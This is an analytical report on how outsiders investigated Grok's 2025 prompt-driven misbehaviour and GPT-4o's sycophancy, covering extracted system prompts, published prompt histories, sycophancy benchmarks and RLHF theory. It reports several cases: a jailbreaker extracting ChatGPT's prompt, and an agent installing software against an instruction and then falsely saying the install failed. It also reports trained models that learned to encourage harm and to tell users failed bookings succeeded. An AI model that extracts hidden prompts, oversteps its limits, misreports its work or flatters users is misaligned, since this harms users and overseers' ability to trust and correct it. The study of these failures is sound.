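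Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist at Princeton, then posted a screenshot in which Grok printed text labelled as the "verbatim" instruction from its system prompt. Defector's *Elon Musk’s Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* (2025) reproduces the text at length. It tells Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and to reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci pointed out that Grok might have made it up.

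Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, thought it had. In his view, which Landymore reports, Grok had used the available evidence to piece together a scenario that roughly matched what had happened. Fraser suspected a different route:

1. A user tags Grok under a post.
2. A separate model, which users never see and which can search the web and X, writes a "Post Analysis" of it.
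3. xAI's software puts this analysis into the text Grok receives.
4. Grok writes its reply from the user's question and the analysis together.

If someone had instructed the separate model to bring up white genocide, Grok would have received a question about a piglet and an analysis about South Africa, and might have responded to both. Grok's own system prompt would have contained nothing unusual. The saved replies partly support each reading.

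| Saved reply | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The "verbatim" instruction that Tufekci posted (Defector) | System prompt, if Grok copied the text and did not invent it |
| Replies in which Grok refers to a "Post Analysis" (Landymore) | Post Analysis |
| An answer about a budget bill: "The context mentions 'Kill the Boer'", but no specific legislation (Dupré) | Post Analysis |
| An answer to "Are we fucked?", which calls the genocide something "I'm instructed to accept as real based on provided facts" (Defector) | Either: "instructed" suggests an order, "provided facts" suggests supplied material |
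| The piglet answer, which raises the subject and then expresses scepticism about "narratives on both sides" (Dupré) | Post Analysis, weakly: an order to accept the claim should have produced more agreement |

The answers about the budget bill and "Are we fucked?" deserve more weight than Tufekci's screenshot because the users in those conversations had not asked Grok about its instructions, and so had not suggested an answer to it. In the budget reply, Grok treats South Africa as part of the material it was supposed to analyse, as Fraser's theory predicts. But "context" can mean everything a model receives, including its system prompt, so the reply is also consistent with an ordinary prompt edit. The piglet answer is even weaker evidence. Riedl told 404 Media that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with others.

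xAI's statement blamed a change to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X". Platformer took this as essentially confirming the system-prompt theory, and The Decoder also described the change as one to the system prompt. This is the natural reading, and xAI had no obvious reason to name the wrong prompt. But programmers also use "prompt" for the whole text a model receives, and a Post Analysis would be part of that. The statement makes Fraser's version less likely without excluding it. A log of the full text Grok received with the piglet video would settle the question, and xAI has not released one.

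The difference affects whether publishing Grok's system prompts, as xAI promised, would expose such a change. If someone slipped the instruction into a separate model, Grok's published prompt would not have included it in May and would not include it if the same thing happened again.

### July 2025: the published prompts as a check

xAI's first release on GitHub included the prompt for the bot that answers tags on X, as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). GitHub keeps a dated history of edits, each called a commit, so outsiders could follow changes to Grok's instructions. Hansen, who described the July instruction about media bias for Fortune, noted that the version from May had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The New York Times compared Grok's answers with these changes, and The Decoder summarised the results.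 By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

The line about "politically incorrect" claims appeared on GitHub at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025). That was a day before the date Hansen gave Fortune and about 31 hours before the code update that xAI later blamed. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* (2025) reports that the line disappeared late on Tuesday 8 July. On 10 July Willison wrote that his "best guess" was that this line and the one about media bias were the root of the problem. Two days later xAI blamed three other lines, and Willison added a correction.

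The two sets of instructions overlap in theme but would affect replies differently. The published line was about what Grok could claim, and it required those claims to be "well substantiated". xAI's line about not being afraid to offend people had no such condition. The other two lines xAI blamed were about how Grok should reply, and they would better explain why it became hateful in hateful threads than the published line does.

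The timing also gives xAI's account some support. If the published line had been enough to cause the posts, Grok should have started praising Hitler on Sunday night or Monday, but according to the reports, the worst posts came on Tuesday. However, xAI updated the repository by hand, so the line may have gone live earlier or later than it appeared on GitHub. Also, many more users were trying to provoke Grok by Tuesday, so the number of bad replies would have grown even if its instructions had stayed the same.

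xAI did not treat the published line as dangerous everywhere. It withdrew the permission from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but The Decoder found a similar one in the prompt of Grok 4. Perhaps xAI had concluded that the line was harmless, or perhaps nobody had updated the other file. Another published change has received less attention. A user whom Zvi quotes noticed that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Without that caution, Grok might well repeat what it found in a hateful thread, and xAI's account does not mention the removal.

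Forum users said the three blamed lines had never appeared in the repository. Willison reported that the line about offending people was absent from the history of the published prompts, and said the set xAI blamed was not among the prompts it had put on GitHub. This is consistent with xAI's account, which called the instructions deprecated. If xAI had retired them before it began publishing prompts in May, they would never have entered the public history. A code update that pulled them in from elsewhere would not have appeared there either.

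By xAI's own account, the published prompt and the text Grok received differed for 16 hours, during the worst failure since xAI began publishing its prompts. Anyone who relied on the repository that day would have studied the wrong lines, as Willison did. He proposed that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. In May, DiResta had already asked for versioned prompts and audit trails of outputs in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (2025). An audit trail that recorded the instructions behind each reply would have exposed the mismatch. She worried that xAI's new openness could be "transparency theater" that ended once it embarrassed Musk.

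The repository was more useful for following repairs. On 15 July Willison could point to the commits that xAI said fixed Grok 4, and to a later edit that added only three words. A commit date alone does not prove when a change was made, because the person who makes the commit can set it. Willison has done so openly, giving his own archive of Anthropic's prompts what he called "fake git commit dates" to make it easier to browse. The dates of the July changes are more reliable because reporters described the changes at the time. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests either that xAI had stopped publishing its prompts or that he no longer counted its repository.

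### The GPT-4o prompts that users extracted

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so outsiders had to extract it from the model. After the Sunday-night patch in April, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Willison asked whether anyone had saved the prompt from before and after the patch. A user called @elder_plinius, who specialises in tricking models into breaking their rules, had saved both versions, and Willison published a comparison.

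In the old prompt, OpenAI told GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preference and to "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, it replaced this with an instruction to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Together with McLaughlin's post, this change seemed to explain the problem. On 30 April Willison wrote that, since OpenAI had not denied it, he had decided to believe that removing the line about the user's vibe was part of the fix.

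OpenAI later confirmed that the line had not caused the fault, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The extracted prompts were probably still genuine, because OpenAI acknowledged changing the system prompt that Sunday night and the new wording fits a patch against flattery. Comparing the two versions shows what OpenAI did to reduce the sycophancy but not what caused it, since a new instruction can suppress a fault that began in the weights.

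If the line had been there for a long time without making GPT-4o unusually sycophantic, it was not enough on its own to cause the April behaviour. It may still have contributed, since the retrained model could have responded more strongly to the same words than its predecessor did. OpenAI could test this by running the withdrawn weights with each prompt, but has not said whether it did. McLaughlin's post attributed the trouble to the system message, but on 2 May OpenAI attributed it to changes in training.

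OpenAI's line resembles the instruction to match a post's tone that xAI blamed in July. OpenAI ruled out its line as the cause, even though both instructions seem like obvious reasons for a chatbot to go along with its users. Judging an instruction by how it reads is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

### Asking the chatbot what went wrong

Language models are good at repeating text they have just received, so when a chatbot prints its system prompt, the output may be useful evidence about that prompt. The chatbot has no similar access to its training or to the code that assembled its input. If someone asks why it misbehaved, it produces a plausible answer from the material it has, including the wording of the question.

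Grok's explanations in May contradicted each other. In one reply that Landymore quotes, it said it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real and that this conflicted with its design. In another, now deleted, it called its behaviour a "programming quirk", according to User Mag (2025). It later denied that xAI had given it any such directive and attributed the behaviour to overweighted training data. Its explanations conflicted again in July. Zvi reproduces a reply in which Grok wrote that "no code was changed for bias", and a user's report that it had said Musk tweaked it to point out Jewish surnames. xAI's statement in May supports the reply about an instruction, but readers could not have told from the replies alone which one to believe.

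Grok also searches X and the web, so it can present users' theories about it as its own admissions. In the conversation Landymore describes, it cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. Grok 4 similarly picked up the surname "MechaHitler" from a search. In response, xAI told the model that outside sources about its identity, behaviour or preferences "cannot be trusted" and that it should not search in such cases.

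A model is much more likely to print an instruction that is in its prompt, so Defector went too far in arguing that if Grok's statement about its instructions was true, that would be "entirely an accident". Outsiders can test an extracted prompt by having several people ask for it in new conversations, with different wording. If they get the same long passage word for word, the model is probably copying it from its prompt. The test works only while the text is unpublished or the model cannot search, since Grok could otherwise find the passage in a screenshot or post.

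Even experienced observers can misread an attempt to extract a system prompt. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, for its system prompt and got a message saying the prompt could not be shown. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes". Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction. He then learned that the website might have failed to display a prompt containing certain formatting tags. He also thought it possible that the fragments people had extracted came from web searches for the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Grok's "Yes" did not help decide between these explanations, because the user had suggested that answer.

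Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, could compare a model's explanations with detailed logs. They studied an AI agent (a model that can run commands by itself) that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to do daily work for a University of Cincinnati laboratory. A second agent had told it not to install a certain tool. Six hours later, the head of the laboratory sent it an article about the tool for discussion. During the conversation he said "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the agent treated this as approval. It installed 107 components, overwrote a registry and tried to run a command with administrator rights within about twelve minutes of receiving the article.

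The next day, without being asked, the agent told the second agent that it had tried to install the tool but that "the process failed" because a piece of software was missing. According to the command log, all 107 components had installed and only a later step had failed. In a later structured debrief with the head of the laboratory, the agent instead described a "catastrophic error" and "motivated reasoning", and said it should have asked for permission again.

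Cuadros and Maiga conclude that investigators should question agents in a structured way rather than rely on what the agents volunteer. The debrief was more informative, but the agent's remorse is not independent evidence of what went wrong inside it. The head of the laboratory had already told it that he had not approved the installation, and his questions shaped its answers, as Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge. In the debrief, the agent also gives inconsistent dates for the order not to install the tool. It first places the order "earlier that day", then a few sentences later calls it a decision based on what was known "yesterday".

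They therefore treated the logs as their main evidence and the agent's explanations as secondary. The logs also showed damage that neither explanation had made clear. The second agent removed one unauthorized package after about 18 hours, but only a full forensic review, three days after the incident, found the 107 components and the overwritten registry. The people who questioned Grok in May had only its replies, many of which soon disappeared.

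## Tests on versions that were still running

When a faulty version stays online, outsiders can repeat a question, change a word and compare the answers, instead of relying on screenshots or the chatbot's own explanations. Users did this with Grok 4 in July 2025, before xAI had fixed the fault. Researchers could test only the versions of GPT-4o from before and after the withdrawn update.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinion

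Within two days of Grok 4's release, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the app shows users some of them. According to Gizmodo, Howard's video shows the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", after which Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel". MacRumors adds that 54 of those 64 sources were about Musk's views, so at least 25 of the web pages were too.

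Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he bought a subscription and got the same result on his first attempt. The displayed steps included a statement that Grok had no personal opinions but that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok searched the web for that stance, then X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

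Willison knew of two other cases in which Grok had looked for Musk's views, and one in which it had instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Four cases are too few to estimate the true rate well. Even in a random sample, three out of four would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, and people are more likely to post surprising cases. MacRumors reports that TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on several controversial topics, while Howard found that less sensitive topics did not trigger it. Outsiders could therefore be confident that the behaviour was real and easy to provoke, but not that it happened in most conversations about politics.

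An instruction to consult Musk was the obvious explanation, so Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Grok printed both, and neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources that represented all sides of a controversial question.

Willison then tried a variation that another user had suggested, replacing "who do you support" with "who should one support". Grok ignored the request for one word, ran five searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides. This suggested to him that asking for Grok's own opinion had set off the search for Musk's views. He guessed that the model had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and he thought there was a good chance nobody had intended the result. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a displayed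 step that fits this guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. According to Willison (2025), it added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The mention of past Grok also covers the case in which Grok had searched for its own statements.

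It is reassuring that Willison and xAI agree, but their accounts are not fully independent, since xAI could have read his post before writing its own. His tests still let him check much that outsiders could not check in other incidents. They confirmed the behaviour and made it less likely that a hidden instruction in the system prompt caused it. They also gave some support to the proposed trigger, though he reported only one run of each wording. The evidence is also better than Grok's "confessions" in May. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, but the searches were actions, with results that Willison could open and read.

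He could not tell from his tests why the model had this habit. xAI wrote that Grok searched for Musk's views "to align itself with the company", but did not say whether anything in training had encouraged this. Its fix was a line in the prompt, which it could write without knowing whether training had played a part.

The fix was also easier to check than a rollback. xAI kept the same model name in service and published the new prompt line, so anyone could repeat the old question and count the searches for Musk. If xAI had changed nothing else, any difference would be due to the prompt.

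Willison could learn all this only because he used the app. He had noted the day before that developers using Grok 4 through the API could not see its reasoning. A developer who asked the same question through the API might have received the answer "Israel" with much less indication of how the model reached it.

### ChatGPT after the rollback

In the simplest test of GPT-4o after the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea metaphorically but said there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. One sensible answer is little evidence of a fix, and CNN reported no answer from the withdrawn version to the same question, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved.

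Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, had more experience with such tests. The day before the rollback, he told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company intended. On 8 May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he blamed OpenAI for not running the right tests, then asked what a sycophancy test would have shown and whether ChatGPT was now fixed.

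By 8 May the update was gone, and outsiders could investigate only whether ChatGPT was fixed. A test during the few days when the update was live could have been small. If the previous version flattered the user in 30 per cent of its answers to a fixed set of questions and the update raised this to 70 per cent, about 20 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take about 350 answers from each. Both figures assume the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Users described the change as obvious, so an outsider who already had a few dozen questions and the previous version's answers could probably have measured it in an afternoon.

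The comparison also depends on knowing which version OpenAI restored, which OpenAI called only "an earlier version". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024. Later reporting from inside OpenAI instead points to a version from March 2025. Programmers could call the November snapshot by its date and test it as often as they liked, but they could reach the March version only while OpenAI kept the moving label chatgpt-4o-latest pointed at it.

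March seems more likely, because OpenAI kept updating ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o between its dated releases, and a rollback normally returns to the most recent version that worked. The article also calls the withdrawn version gpt-4o-2025-04-25, a name that is not in OpenAI's list of snapshots.

### Sycophancy in other versions of GPT-4o

Myra Cheng's sycophancy benchmark used a version of GPT-4o that predated the April update. In a later study, Cheng (2025) gave 11 leading models and people the same accounts of users' actions. The models endorsed the actions 50 per cent more often than people did, and they endorsed them even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The average over 11 models does not show how any one version of GPT-4o behaved, but a fault shared by so many models cannot come only from one company's April update.

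In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app to find out how ChatGPT responded to people who were sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories, and whether tests through the API gave the same results. The team included Zeynep Tufekci, who had posted the screenshot of Grok's supposed instruction in May.

The team took 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing set of such tests. In one, a user who had slept for two hours believed that lifts were stopping at whichever floor he or she thought of. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied each message across by hand. They used paid accounts, and temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next. Each of the 14 openings was run with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the app and the API, for a total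 of 56 conversations.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as sycophancy, and four positive ones, such as pushing back against a false belief. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average total strength per reply, so a model with one moderate instance of flattery in every reply would score 2 for sycophancy.

| Average score per reply, from Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
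|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All four negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| All four positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

Months after the rollback, GPT-4o in the app still praised these users regularly, about twice as often as GPT-5 did. It also did things more harmful than praise. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake official denial to go with it.

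The sycophancy scores are among the less reliable ones. The two assistants' grades for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Each score averages 280 replies, which evens out random disagreement but not a difference in what the graders counted as flattery. The grades agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.52, when Kirgis and colleagues combined the behaviours into positive and negative groups. The study also used conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, so its scores don't measure how often GPT-4o flattered people in everyday use.

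### Why the API and the app disagreed

Researchers usually test models through the API because software can send thousands of questions cheaply. chatgpt-4o-latest was meant to match ChatGPT, so GPT-4o should have given similar results through the API and in the app. But the negative score was 70 per cent higher through the API, and the app referred users to help about 40 times as often.

Even with identical weights, the app's system prompt could have caused this, as could any filters and tools it may add. OpenAI might also run a compressed copy of the weights in only one of the two places, or give the two versions different post-training. It had also announced that it might send sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this routing also applied to the API.

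Routing would be a particular problem for anyone studying GPT-4o, because another model might have written some of the replies. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app spent the first five turns calming the user and recommending professional help, then began to escalate rapidly around turn seven. A switch between models could cause this change, but a single model could also change this way during a long conversation, and no one can tell from the grades which happened.

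The API was a better guide to ChatGPT's flattery than to its reinforcement of delusions. The gap in sycophancy scores, 1.98 against 1.66, is well within the margin of error, while the gap in reinforcing delusions is not. If ChatGPT's system prompt still contained April's instruction against flattery, it does not seem to have made much difference in these conversations, although the graders agreed only weakly, so a moderate effect could have been missed.

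Researchers also cannot estimate how a model behaves in the app simply by scaling down API results. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 showed fewer positive behaviours and slightly more negative ones in the app. API tests also leave out ChatGPT's memory, which may make negative behaviour worse. Kirgis and colleagues excluded memory from their app tests too by using temporary chats, so their scores may understate what long-standing users experienced.

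Test results can also become badly outdated within two months, even when the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages. GPT-4o had changed little, but GPT-5 had gone from about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones to a large majority of positive ones.

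### From the restored version back to the update

None of these tests measured the withdrawn update while it was live, and some may not have measured the restored version either. OpenAI said in May that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier, and it could easily have made another before October.

| Test | Version tested | Place relative to the April update |
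|---|---|---|
| Cheng's benchmark | A GPT-4o from late 2024 | Before |
| CNN's question | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, just after the rollback | After: the restored version |
| SpiralBench, as Kirgis and colleagues report it | chatgpt-4o-latest, mid-August 2025 | After: the restored version or a later one |
| Kirgis and colleagues, API | chatgpt-4o-latest, early October 2025 | After: the restored version or a later one |
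| Kirgis and colleagues, app | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after GPT-5's release in August 2025 | After: the restored version or a later one, possibly with routing |

If the restored version still flattered people, the rollback did not remove the whole fault, and at least some of the causes probably predated the update. The results from autumn 2025 and later reporting on OpenAI's internal tests both suggest this. They are still consistent with OpenAI's claim that the restored version was "more balanced", because a model can be more balanced than the withdrawn update and still flatter its users far too much.

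Measuring flattery in the restored version also doesn't show how much the April changes added. Suppose the restored version flatters users in 30 of 100 test answers. If the withdrawn update did so in 35, most of the fault was already there, and the thumbs signal that OpenAI blamed can have contributed little. If it did so in 90, something in the update made a large difference. An outsider who has results only for the restored version can't tell which is true.

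A good result in the app after the rollback would also have been ambiguous, since OpenAI's new system prompt might have produced it. Tests of a dated snapshot from 2024 avoid this problem. They also provide the clearest evidence of causes that predate the April changes, because OpenAI made the snapshot before any of those changes existed. They are weaker evidence of what ChatGPT's users experienced in the days before the update, when the app may have been running a newer model.

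### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model again, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

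The API label chatgpt-4o-latest ended a few days later, on 16 February according to VentureBeat or 17 February according to OpenAI's notice to developers. Since then, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to repeat the GPT-4o half of Kirgis and colleagues' study in the app or through that label.

Other versions lasted longer. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said that the retired models would remain in the API. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of OpenAI's email to developers, gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several audio and web search versions. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models separately, ended its standard service for the May and August 2024 snapshots on 31 March.

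In OpenAI's terminology, a "deprecated" model still works until its shutdown date. In late 2026 developers were expecting OpenAI to shut down GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027, so until then researchers can apparently run at least one of the dated snapshots from 2024. If DeepLearning.AI's article is right about November 2024, the snapshots they can run may include the model that OpenAI restored. They could measure how much that model flatters people when it runs without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory, but they would have no April version to compare it with.

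## Theory and experiments that recreate the causes the companies named

Outsiders cannot run the withdrawn versions, but they can recreate the suspected causes in other models. OpenAI said a reward signal based on users' clicks had likely contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and xAI said it had used ablations to trace Grok's July posts to three lines of instructions. Researchers have studied training on people's ratings in some detail, and one team did so before the April update. They have done much less work on Grok's instructions, and no outsider appears to have published a test of those three lines.

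### How a reward changes a model's answers

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training in which the reward comes from people's judgements.

They start from a standard description of this training, in which the model should earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from where it started. A number called β sets the balance, and a larger β lets training push the model further. The ideal result has an exact form:

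new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β*r*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the answer's reward and exp(β*r*) is its weight. *Z* is the average weight of the answers the model gave before training, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 2, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 7.4.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. The user is wrong, so the model can either agree or correct the mistake. Let *A* be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Shapira and colleagues prove that:

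change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones, and negative when they have smaller weights. Training therefore raises agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. It also contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate of agreement before training. If the model already corrects the mistake almost every time, *p* is close to 0, so the reward usually has little effect.

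When training is weak (β is small), agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this simpler test the mean-gap condition. When training is strong, averages can mislead because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight. Suppose every correcting answer earns 1 point, while one agreeing answer in ten earns 3 points and the others earn nothing. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3 points. If the model agreed 20 per cent of the time before training, a β of 0.5 lowers that to 17 per cent, but a β of 2 raises it to 58 per cent. A developer who compared only average scores could approve this reward and end up with a sycophantic model.

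These results hold for any fixed reward, including one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Shapira and colleagues also analyse how a reward comes to favour agreement when raters choose between pairs of answers. The reward may favour correction even if raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent in the tenth. It wins 54 per cent of all votes, yet the learned reward favours correction on average, because only a very large difference in score can explain the result in the tenth pair. This part of the theory applies less directly to GPT-4o, since a thumbs click rates a single answer.

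### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reinforcement learning, a model agrees with a certain false belief 20 per cent of the time and corrects it the other 80 per cent, so the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers is 0.25. β is 2, and the primary reward gives correcting answers 1 point more than agreeing ones. Training multiplies the ratio by exp(−2), which is about 0.135. The ratio falls to 0.034, so the model then agrees 3.3 per cent of the time.

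For the next version, the developer gives equal weight to the primary reward, which favours correction by 1 point, and a ratings reward, which favours agreement by 0.6 points. The combined reward favours correction by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training now multiplies the ratio of agreement to correction by exp(−0.4), about 0.67, and the model agrees 14.4 per cent of the time.

The combined reward still favours correction, and training still makes the model agree less than it did before training. But users never see the starting model. They compare the new version with the previous one, and the new one agrees more than four times as often. The remedy for sycophancy proposed by Shapira and colleagues would not prevent this increase. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop training from raising agreement above its starting rate. In this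 example, training lowers agreement from its starting rate of 20 per cent, so the penalty would be zero.

Some of the increase comes from weakening the primary reward. If the developer halved the primary reward and added nothing, agreement would be 8.4 per cent. Adding the ratings reward causes the rest of the increase. OpenAI suspected both effects in the April update.

Other changes can produce the same 14.4 per cent with no ratings reward at all:

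| Invented case | Agreement before training | β | Points by which the reward favours correction | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward alone | 20% | 2 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Primary reward at half weight, nothing added | 20% | 2 | 0.5 | 8.4% |
| Half primary reward, half ratings reward | 20% | 2 | 0.2 | 14.4% |
| Primary reward alone, after fresher data raised the starting rate | 55.3% | 2 | 1 | 14.4% |
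| Primary reward alone, with much weaker training | 20% | 0.4 | 1 | 14.4% |

An outsider who measured 3.3 per cent in one version and 14.4 per cent in the next could not tell which of the last three rows applied, because the final rate depends on the starting rate, β and the reward, none of which the outsider knows. The April update included fresher data, so anyone who wants to check OpenAI's account faces this problem. If OpenAI kept a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, it could test that copy to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. In the example, that model would agree about 20 per cent of the time if the ratings were responsible and about 55 per cent if the data were.

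### Whether real rewards favour agreement

The theory does not establish how often real rewards favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences and used to score answers. The models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). The questions came from collections of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

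For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average reward-model scores of the two sets. The supportive answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

Next they generated several answers to each prompt with a Llama 3 model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

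The scores may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user produces more encouraging prose as well as more agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The selection result is also close to a mathematical certainty, since a reward that favours agreeing answers will tend to pick them. The experiment mainly adds that a gap measured on answers written under instruction carries over to answers the model gives naturally. The reinforcement-learning result is a single comparison between two versions. Reward models inside companies are often much larger, and outsiders cannot use OpenAI's to score answers.

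In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked at the human choices that developers use to train reward models. They used a language model to rate how far answers agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and to assess whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its labels for whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of human labels in 92 per cent of 299 test cases.

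The team studied three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers played the user and chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers from different models on an open website. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

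| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in all three collections was a tie. Much of the preference also comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by rewarding agreement in general. Chatbot Arena's voters, however, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is probably the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because ordinary users judge answers to their own questions. Many of the replies that embarrassed OpenAI showed this kind of agreement, endorsing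 people's anger or bad decisions.

Shapira and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and it can't be tested by comparing the three collections because they differ in too many other ways.

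### Training models on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most dramatic results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They published their experiments in November 2024, five months before the April update, so they cannot have designed them to fit OpenAI's explanation.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made the approved answers more likely and the others less likely, and the team repeated the cycle several times. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

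- When users wanted support for drug use, theft or violence and rewarded it, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- When users revealed their political opinions, the model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

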